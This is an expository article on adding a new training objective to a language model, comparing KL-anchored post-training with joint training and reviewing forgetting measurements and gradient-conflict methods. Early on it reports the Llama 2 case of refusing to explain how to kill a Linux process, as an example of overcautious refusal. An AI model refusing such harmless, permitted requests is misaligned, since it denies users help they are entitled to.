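# Adding a New Objective to a Trained Model: Anchored Training Afterwards or Joint Training from the Start

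## The two ways of adding a goal, and what it means to preserve behaviour

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its loss, a score of how badly it does at its goal. Developers often want to add another goal, and they can do so in two broad ways. In *anchored training*, they train the finished model on the new goal, with an extra term in the loss that penalises differences from the original model. In *joint training*, they include the new goal in the loss from the start, so the model learns both goals together. Either way, the new goal can make the model worse at other things. Evidence on which method does less damage comes from continual learning (the study of training one model on a series of tasks), multi-task training and AI safety.

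Suppose a language model must also learn to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions for making a nerve agent. Such a model goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. Preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better to shift the model towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These stages overlap because preference training often uses reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) uses the term post-training for the stages after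 pretraining in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In anchored training, the developer adds the refusals after all this, while keeping the model close to a frozen copy of itself, the *reference policy*. Joint training includes refusals in the data from the first step of pretraining.

Adding a goal can damage existing behaviour, as when a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. Lambert recounts a well-known test from around the release of Meta's Llama 2 chat models in 2023, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The model declines to help harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone for such cases, because the developer's data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed model also played a part.

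### Putting a number on departure

To penalise departure from the reference policy, the developer needs a measure of it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the model can only answer the Linux question or refuse it. The reference policy answers 99% of the time and refuses 1%. After safety training, the model refuses half the time. With the new model as $P$ and the reference as $Q$, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.01)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.99)$, or about 1.61 nats. If the refusal rate had risen only from 1% to 2%, the divergence would have been about 0.004 nats.

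The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in the first case lowers the figure to about 0.64. Post-training mostly puts the new model first. Lambert explains that the penalty is then large wherever the new model gives high probability to something to which the reference gave low probability. If the new model suddenly started refusing Linux questions, that would raise the penalty, but only if such questions appear among the training prompts, because the penalty is an average over those prompts.

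With this in hand the two losses take one line each. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference policy:

$$\text{anchored: } L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\qquad\qquad \text{joint: } L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

The penalty term is the *anchor*, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Other anchors penalise changes to the weights themselves. When the new goal is a reward, the anchored problem has an exact solution, which is a reweighted copy of the reference policy. The anchored loss requires a copy of the old model but none of its training data, while the joint loss requires that data instead of the model.

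*Forgetting* is the loss of performance or behaviour that the model had before the new training. *Interference* is harm that training on one goal does to another because the two share weights, for instance when their gradients push the same weight in opposite directions. Interference can also happen in joint training, where the model may have no earlier behaviour to forget. *Replay* means mixing old data, or text that the old model generated, into training on the new goal.

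The *Pareto front* is the set of results at which neither goal can improve without making the other worse. If one model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, and another refuses 90% and answers 95%, both can lie on the front. A model that scores 88% on both does not, because each of the other models does better on both. A claim that one training method preserves more behaviour than another means little unless the two models have learned the new goal equally well, because a model that barely learned to refuse will have forgotten very little.

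### Three choices that usually come bundled

The choice between anchored and joint training involves three separate decisions: when to add the new goal, what signal to use to protect the old behaviour, and which weights to start training from. Four combinations of these decisions cover most of the published work.

| Case | When the goal enters | What protects the old behaviour | Starting weights | In the refusal example |
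|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored fine-tuning | After training | Nothing in the loss | The finished model | Train on refusals alone |
| Anchored training | After training | Penalty on departure from the reference policy | The finished model | Train on refusals and penalise other changes |
| Fine-tuning with replay | After training | Old data, or text from the old model | The finished model | Train on refusals mixed with ordinary text and chats |
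| Joint training from the start | At the first step | The old loss on the old data | Random | Put refusals into the pretraining data |

Comparing anchored training with joint training from the start changes every column at once. If the anchored model comes out better, the reason could equally be the anchor, the late timing or the head start from finished weights. Experiments that change one column at a time are more informative. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, ran a sweep of this kind, varying how early the target data came in and how much old data accompanied it. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on generic web text. Replay and early introduction of the target data both reduced forgetting substantially, which is some evidence that timing and protection matter separately.

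Replay is the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a study of when to introduce specialised data. In practice, training recipes often combine it with an anchor. The reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe ChatGPT inherited, used both a KL penalty and a term that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text. Lambert explains that OpenAI added the second term to repair drops on public language benchmarks, so the KL penalty alone had evidently not been enough to prevent them.

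Even when nothing in the loss protects old behaviour, a low learning rate reduces forgetting by making each update to the weights small. The model then needs proportionally more steps to reach the same result on the new task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in old data (replay) removes this trade-off, so the model could learn at a high rate and still forget little. A comparison that uses the same learning rate for both methods may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

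### Preserved compared with what?

With anchored training, the developer can test directly whether behaviour was preserved. They have the reference policy's weights, so they can give the old and new models the same prompts and compare the answers. If the old model explained how to stop a Linux process and the new one reliably declines, the new training removed that behaviour.

Joint training from the start never produces a model with everything except the refusal goal, so there is no earlier model to compare with. Preserving behaviour then has to mean that the model behaves as it would have if the developer had left that goal out. The only direct way to check is to train a second model with the same recipe but without the refusal goal, which doubles the cost of pretraining.

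Even the second model would vary from one training run to another. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. The seed changed only the initial weights and how the same text was grouped into batches. Average accuracy at a given size was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs, but the individual answers varied. On multiple-choice questions, two runs agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two models that spread their answers evenly over four options, that means giving the same answer to roughly five questions in eight.

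This figure should not be applied to large models, because these models are tiny and large ones that get most questions right are bound to agree more often. The problem persists in somewhat larger models, though. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. It still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights differed.

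So a developer who compares a jointly trained model with a single control run, question by question, will find many "lost" answers that have nothing to do with refusals. A sound comparison needs several control runs, to check whether the jointly trained model differs from them more than they differ from one another.

Anchored training therefore faces the stricter standard, because it has to reproduce one particular model, including its quirks, while joint training only has to produce a model that could pass for one of its siblings. A jointly trained model could meet its standard perfectly and still answer a third of a test differently from any given sibling. The right standard depends on whether anyone already relies on a particular model's answers. A company whose customers have built software on a deployed model cares about that model's answers, while a developer about to start a new pretraining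 run has no such customers yet. The stricter standard also needs an exception for harmful behaviour, since the reference policy may well answer the nerve-agent question, and nobody wants to preserve that.

### Averages and individual answers

Most studies of forgetting compare average scores before and after training, but an average can stay level while the model loses some correct answers and gains others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) counts these losses and gains separately. The study covers nearly 30 pairs of publicly released models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of further training. Both models in a pair answered the same questions, from close to 100 subject areas, with at least three random seeds. *Forgetting* is the share of all questions that the model got right before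 the training and wrong after, and *backward transfer* is the share of all questions that it got wrong before and right after.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these flips come from guessing, so they subtract an estimate of that share. If accuracy before training is $a$ and each question has $k$ options, the estimated share of questions answered correctly by luck is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. They multiply this by the error rate after training and subtract the result from the raw share of flips. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test is 70% both before and after training, and 10% of questions went from right to wrong. Lucky guesses account for 0.3/3 = 10% of answers, so the expected share of flips due to guessing is 10% × 30% = 3%. Adjusted forgetting is therefore 7%, while comparing average accuracy would show none.

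A selection of their results, as percentages of all questions after the adjustment:

| Model and training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama 8B, reasoning training | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| s1.1 32B, reasoning training on a small dataset | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B, large narrow dataset | 17.7 | 6.7 |
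| OpenMath2 8B, large narrow dataset | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The Llama row makes the case for counting items. The share of questions that the model truly knew, by their estimate, went from 54.5% to 55.1%, which looks like nothing happening. Underneath, about a tenth of the questions went each way. Mathematics gained 19.3% and lost 7.3%, while the category called "culture" lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. (That category consists of just two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, so its figure deserves less weight than its size suggests.)

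Overall, Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect, except after training on narrow data. Among the reasoning models, forgetting did not differ systematically between SFT and reinforcement learning, but models trained on a broad mix of data forgot less than those trained on mathematics or code alone. These comparisons are between released models that differ in many ways, and none of them isolates the effect of an anchor.

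The sizes of these numbers are also less certain than their order. The guessing correction treats a lucky guess before training and an error afterwards as independent, but a model mostly guesses at the same hard questions both times. In the example above, if the model knew the same questions before and after training and guessed at the rest, guessing alone would flip 7.5% of the answers from right to wrong, but the correction would subtract only 3 percentage points. A stricter count, restricted to answers that agreed across two seeds, showed the same overall trends, so the ranking of models probably holds.

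Part of the forgetting also concerns the format of answers. Some code-trained models put the right answer inside a program, or replied with a number where the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues had a second language model read the answers to catch such cases. They note that when an answer changes from right to wrong, the model may still have the knowledge, but it may be harder to elicit.

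Asking each question many times avoids most of the guessing problem. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of small open models 2,000 questions, ten times each. For the Llama pair, the usual method of asking once and taking the model's most likely answer missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested OpenAI's commercial models by asking 900 questions 50 times each and counting a change only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. Average accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 6% of the problems. On an instruction-following test, the average rose by 1.9 points, but performance fell on 8.3% of items. When they shuffled the version labels to simulate no real change, their procedure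 flagged practically nothing, so these losses are not sampling noise. They chose tests on which the models could either improve or get worse, and easier tests would show smaller shares of losses. Outsiders also cannot tell what OpenAI changed between versions, so the result helps with measuring preservation but doesn't show how to achieve it.

Whether a model's answers are right or wrong is only part of its behaviour. Xu and Wu found that instruction following dropped by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under scoring that allowed small formatting errors. Whether the newer model had lost anything depends on whether someone's software needs the exact format. *CapTrack* (2026), a framework for measuring forgetting after post-training, counts harmful drift in a model's default preferences or reliability as forgetting, alongside lost knowledge.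 Across several model families, the drift was particularly strong in robustness and default preferences. The habit of refusing Linux questions is a drift in default preferences, and a test of factual knowledge would not detect it.

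## Anchoring to a reference policy: the formula, the guarantee and the argument

Most claims about what an anchor preserves go back to the exact solution that anchored training has when the new goal is a reward. Write $r(y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to some prompt. The developer wants the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

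averaged over the training prompts. This is the anchored loss with its sign reversed, since training lowers a loss but raises a reward. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular way to restrain a model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as of 2026.

### A reweighted copy of the old model

To derive the solution, write the divergence out as a sum and take the factor $-\beta$ outside:

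$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The reward now sits where a log-probability could sit, so it can be absorbed into the reference. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it gives $J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

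Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B and C.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The weaker anchor lets the model drop A almost entirely, but B stays exactly twice as likely as C throughout. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities equals the log of that ratio in the reference, plus the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. When the rewards are equal, the ratio is the same as in the reference for any $\beta$.

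At the optimum, answers to a prompt that earn the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. This is the precise sense in which an anchor preserves behaviour. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the optimum on that prompt is the reference policy itself. So a reward that depends only on whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and gives every reply about Linux the same score, should leave the Linux replies unchanged. If anchored training does damage them, either the replies earned different rewards or training missed the optimum. Training can always miss the optimum, because the formula sets the probabilities for each prompt independently, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all prompts.

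*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy serves as the prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated belief.

How much of the prior survives depends on $\beta$. If the reference gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, but when $\beta$ is small nearly all of the probability can go to a few answers. GX-Chen and colleagues work out a case with a commonly used setting, $\beta=0.001$, in which two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. The optimum makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, so in practice users will never see the other. A corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the nonzero probabilities that the model cannot collapse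 onto a few answers, which is true only in the sense that no answer's probability reaches exactly zero.

### What a small divergence guarantees

The divergence also limits how far behaviour can move, by an inequality named after the mathematician Mark Pinsker. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker’s Bound*, gives it as

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of answers. It follows that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a refusal rate or an accuracy, moves by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the example with β = 1, the bound is 0.25 and the probability of A actually fell by 0.24. With β = 0.25, the bound is 0.71 and the fall was 0.66. The appeal of the guarantee is that it covers every such quantity at once, including ones that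 nobody thought to test.

However, this bound stops being useful at 2 nats, where it reaches 1, because no probability can shift by more than that. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends a less familiar alternative, $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which always stays below 1. It still gives 0.93 at 2 nats, so it rarely helps much. And 2 nats is not a lot for a whole answer, because the divergences of the individual tokens add up. A model that drifts by only 0.01 nats per token has moved 5 nats over a 500-token answer, where even Canonne's preferred bound allows a shift of 0.997.

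Averaging over prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them. If the Linux questions, on which a jump from 1% to 50% refusals came to 1.61 nats, make up one training prompt in a thousand, they add only 0.0016 nats to the average. A developer watching the average would not notice the change, even though Pinsker's inequality still holds. The inequality gives no bound for prompts outside the training set.

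### Forward, reverse and what the software computes

The objective above uses the *reverse* KL divergence, with the new policy first. Putting the reference first gives the *forward* KL divergence, which penalises the new model for giving low probability to outputs the reference often produced. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum for this case, $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example with β = 0.25, the probability of A is 0.16 with the forward anchor and 0.04 with the reverse anchor. With β = 0.1, the figures are 0.07 and 0.0001. A forward anchor therefore preserves much more of the reference's behaviour, good or bad.

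GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible model can preserve several clusters of good answers whether it is anchored with reverse KL or forward KL. The strength of the anchor and the size of the reward differences relative to the reference probabilities matter more than the choice between the two. Textbooks often say that reverse KL picks one cluster and forward KL covers them all, but that intuition comes from fitting simple distributions and does not carry over to flexible models.

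Developers estimate the reverse divergence by sampling answers from the model in training and comparing their log-probabilities under that model and the reference. The forward version needs samples from the reference, and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason it is rare in RLHF. The paper also reports that two popular algorithms apply different penalties. The older, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), subtracts the log-ratio $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward, which gives the correct gradient. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against others to the same prompt, uses a different estimate, and its pull back towards the reference becomes $1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$.

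PPO's and GRPO's pulls are nearly equal when the model is close to the reference. For an answer that has become ten times as likely as before, PPO's pull is 2.3 and GRPO's is 0.9, and GRPO's can never exceed 1 however much more likely the answer becomes. For an answer that has become ten times rarer, PPO's pull is again 2.3, but GRPO's is 9. GRPO therefore resists increases in an answer's probability weakly and decreases strongly, as a forward KL anchor does. GX-Chen and colleagues remark that GRPO may have ended up with forward KL by accident. Two studies that both report "a KL penalty" may thus have used rather different anchors.

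### Anchoring the weights

Before output penalties became standard, work on continual learning mostly anchored the weights. The simplest version adds $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$ to the loss, which treats a change to any weight as equally bad. Elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, corrects this by scaling each weight's penalty:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\mathrm{ref},i})^2$$

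Here $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the model's outputs on the old task respond to weight $i$. For small weight changes, this sum approximates the KL divergence on the old task's data, so the method in effect anchors the model's outputs with little compute, though it needs some old data to calculate $F_i$.

In a third method, the developer trains without an anchor and then averages the old and new weights, $(1-\alpha)\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\alpha\theta$, choosing $\alpha$ after training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared this with early stopping, two distance penalties, a penalty on changes in output and low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on to the weights. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to be helpful and harmless, and measured changes in its question answering, reading comprehension and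 translation. Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered reward, and plain averaging had a better Pareto front than nearly all the others. A comparison with a KL penalty under PPO gave similar results.

Averaging beat replay on two of three benchmarks, although replay used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues think this is probably because the replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus. The result dates from 2023 and comes mostly from one small model, so it doesn't settle whether averaging beats replay for current models. Lambert observes that most alternatives to the KL penalty are used in one generation of models and dropped by the next. Averaging has stayed in use longer than the distance penalties, partly because one training run yields the whole range of trade-offs.

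### The case for anchoring

The argument that an anchor will preserve a model's existing behaviour needs three premises:

1. The behaviour worth keeping is what the reference policy does.
2. A model that stays close to the reference on the training prompts also stays close on other prompts.
3. Some policy near the reference does well at the new goal.

If all three hold, a developer can add the goal cheaply, without the old training data and without listing every behavior that should survive. The last advantage is considerable because a test suite protects only what it covers, while the reference policy contains all the model's behaviors, including rare ones.

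*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind in a toy model, where reasoning is a walk through a tree and each step is either easy (likely) or hard (unlikely). Reinforcement learning without an anchor concentrates on the easy paths until the probability of any hard path approaches zero, and the model then fails the problems that only a hard path solves. A KL penalty helps the model keep some probability on the hard paths. Bu and colleagues caution that their setting leaves out too much for the result to apply directly to large models.

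### When the reference is wrong

The obvious trouble with the first premise is that reference policies make mistakes, and an anchor protects those too. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this exact for tasks where a checker can mark each answer right or wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference answers correctly. The forward divergence then splits into three parts:

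$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=D_{\text{split}}+p\,D_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,D_{\text{wrong}}$$

Each $D$ on the right is itself a forward divergence between the two models. $D_{\text{split}}$ compares how often they are right, so it penalises any change in that rate, including an improvement. $D_{\text{right}}$ penalises changes in the mix of right answers, and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ does the same for wrong answers, although nobody wants to preserve that mix.

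With a reward of 1 for a right answer and an ordinary reverse anchor, the optimal policy's log-odds of being right are the reference's plus $1/\beta$, so it is always right more often than the reference but never perfect. In the three-answer example, a model that was right 30% of the time rises to 54% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.25. The proposed remedy, *correctness-conditioned KL*, keeps only $D_{\text{right}}$. In the example, its optimum at any β gives A probability 0, B 2/3 and C 1/3, which eliminates errors while preserving the 2:1 ratio of B to C.

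The researchers first tested this on a small simulated problem with 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct, and a reference policy that chose a correct one about 10% of the time. When the methods were matched at about 96% accuracy, policies trained with the conditioned anchor kept using more of the correct actions than those trained with the ordinary anchors. The researchers then trained three Qwen3 language models on mathematics and afterwards on general chat, and measured how much of their mathematical ability remained. During the chat stage, they applied each anchor only to a store of at most 512 old mathematics prompts.

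| During chat training | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before it) | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No anchor | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Imitating the reference's right answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
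| Correctness-conditioned KL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Maths is measured by average accuracy in per cent, and chat by a reward model's score. The conditioned anchor did best overall at every size, but its lead shrank to almost nothing at 4 billion parameters. Training on the reference policy's own correct answers, a form of replay, retained as much maths accuracy as the conditioned anchor at every size. The gain from conditioning was mostly in chat, and mostly in the smallest model.

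Full reverse KL did worse than no anchor on both measures at 4 billion parameters. The researchers had chosen its strength, β = 0.001, on the 1.7-billion model, so a poor setting could explain the result. At that strength the theoretical gap in correctness is far too small to notice, and the mathematics prompts carried no reward during the chat stage. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to retain an old skill, but it does not test whether a full anchor makes a model keep its errors. Correctness-conditioned KL also needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easy for mathematics and much harder for tone or tact.

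A reference policy can also be out of date. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that models lose skills they learned earlier in the same reinforcement learning run, even when the set of prompts never changes. They measured how far the model's current success rate on each problem was below its best so far. When they trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics without an anchor, the average gap at the end was 17.5 percentage points. Replaying the model's own past successes cut the gap to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%.

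An anchor to the starting model cannot protect a skill that the starting model lacked. In mathematics, where the starting models had much left to learn, a KL penalty led to smaller gains and more forgetting than replay at the same learning rate. In coding, where the starting models could already solve within 64 attempts nearly every problem they would ever solve, the penalty preserved most of that coverage. Both results fit the first premise, since an anchor is about as useful as its reference model.

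### Prompts outside the training set

No theorem supports the second premise, and each update changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. Two models could agree on every request about weapons and still differ greatly on French poetry. Only experiments can show whether this happens in practice, and Lambert summarises one encouraging study in which distance from the reference policy on the new task's prompts closely tracked forgetting elsewhere.

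A developer can also avoid relying on the premise by measuring the divergence on the prompts that matter, as the Qwen3 experiment did with its stored mathematics data. This requires some old data, or at least old prompts, and again protects only what someone chose to include.

### Goals far from the reference

The third premise fails when the new goal calls for something the reference almost never does. Suppose the reference refuses the nerve-agent question 1% of the time and the developer wants 99%. The divergence on that prompt must be at least 4.5 nats, and if the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, β must be no higher than about 0.11. The same β applies to every other prompt, so the anchor is also weaker wherever the reward is flawed. If the reference refuses one time in a million, reinforcement learning has a more basic problem, since the model would hardly ever produce a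 refusal to reward.

Lowering β does not make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that an anchored optimum never favours the rarer of two equally rewarded answers, because it preserves the reference's ratio between them. Preserving the ratio seems desirable when the reference's preferences are sound. To make the two answers equally likely, they propose raising the rare one's reward by β times the log of the common-to-rare ratio. In the three-answer example with β = 1, a bonus of 0.69 for C makes it as likely as B.

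Another response is to let the reference move. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) either blended the new weights into the reference at every step or replaced the reference after a fixed number of steps. They applied both methods to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and includes the reference in its loss, and to two related methods. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, periodic replacement raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, from 18.2% to 27.7%. However, a reference that moves too fast provides little anchoring. In a summarisation task with a smaller model, the model trained by blending in 80% of the new weights at each step lost to the one trained with ordinary DPO in 75% of comparisons.

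In theory, resetting the reference to the current model during training is equivalent to weakening the anchor. If training reaches the optimum each time, four rounds at β = 1 with a reset after each end where one round at β = 0.25 would. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets worked better than either starting with a lower β or lowering β on a matching schedule. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the model near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

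Recent methods differ on whether to keep the KL term. According to Liu and colleagues, DAPO, a method for training on automatically checked answers, drops it to improve performance, while ProRL, another such method, keeps it and resets the reference periodically. These results concern answer quality and are only indirect evidence of whether the model still behaves as it used to. After a reset, both the penalty and Pinsker's bound apply to the latest reference, so the model can move far from the one its users knew through many small steps.

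## Joint training as one weighted loss, and how objectives interfere

Joint training protects the old behaviour by keeping its loss in the total, $L_{\text{old}}+\lambda L_{\text{new}}$, from the first step to the last.

In practice, developers seldom add up two losses. They mix the data, drawing each training example from the new goal's data with probability $p$ and from the old data otherwise. The average loss over that stream is

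$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{old}}+p\,L_{\text{new}}=(1-p)\left[L_{\text{old}}+\frac{p}{1-p}\,L_{\text{new}}\right]$$

The factor in front only rescales the loss, so training on data mixed in fixed proportions minimises the weighted sum with $\lambda=p/(1-p)$. If one example in ten is a refusal, $\lambda$ is 1/9.

This holds only on average, and the make-up of each batch also matters. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 750 million parameters on equal shares of six kinds of English text, using three batching schemes that all minimise the same sum. Accuracy on four tests averaged 46.4% when every batch contained all six kinds, 44.3% when each batch held a single kind, in rotation, and 42.7% when that kind was chosen at random.

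### When gradients conflict

The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. A small step of size $\eta$ against the new loss's gradient, $g_{\text{new}}$, changes the old loss by about $-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$, where $g_{\text{old}}$ is the old loss's gradient. If the inner product is negative, the step increases the old loss. Researchers call such gradients conflicting.

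Take a model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the losses

$$L_{\text{old}}=(x-2)^2+y^2,\qquad L_{\text{new}}=x^2+(y-2)^2$$

The old loss is lowest at (2, 0) and the new loss at (0, 2). Suppose training has reached (1, 0), where the gradients are $g_{\text{old}}=(-2,0)$ and $g_{\text{new}}=(2,-4)$. Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. Their sum is (0, −4), and a step of 0.1 against it moves the model to (1, 0.4). The new loss falls from 5 to 3.56, but the old loss rises from 1 to 1.16.

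Gradient projection removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. The best-known version, PCGrad, dates from 2020 and does this to both:

$$g_{\text{old}}'=g_{\text{old}}-\frac{g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}}{\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{new}}=(-2,0)+\tfrac{4}{20}(2,-4)=(-1.6,-0.8)$$

$$g_{\text{new}}'=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{old}}=(2,-4)+\tfrac{4}{4}(-2,0)=(0,-4)$$

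The corrected gradients add up to (−1.6, −4.8), and a step against that sum lowers both losses. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes a one-sided version for fine-tuning a model on a user's task without losing its safety training. This version projects only the user's gradient and adds the safety gradient unchanged. If the old goal is protected in the example, the total is (−2, −4).

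| Update from (1, 0), step size 0.1 | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| (Before the step) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Plain sum | 1.16 | 3.56 |
| Both gradients projected | 0.94 | 3.66 |
| Only the new gradient projected | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Projection's apparent advantage after one step is weak evidence about where training ends. In this example the Pareto-optimal models are the points on the straight line between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Two-sided projection with very small steps stops on that line at about (1.38, 0.62), where the old loss is 0.76 and the new loss is 3.8. Minimising $L_{\text{old}}+\lambda L_{\text{new}}$ with $\lambda=0.45$ leads to the same point. With $\lambda=1$, training ends at (1, 1), where both losses are 2 and the old one has doubled. Comparing projection only with equal weights would therefore make it seem better at preserving the old behaviour, even though joint training with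 a smaller $\lambda$ preserves it just as well.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) state the general result that if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, as here), every point on the Pareto front minimises some weighted sum of them. No algorithm can therefore beat well-chosen fixed weights trained to convergence.

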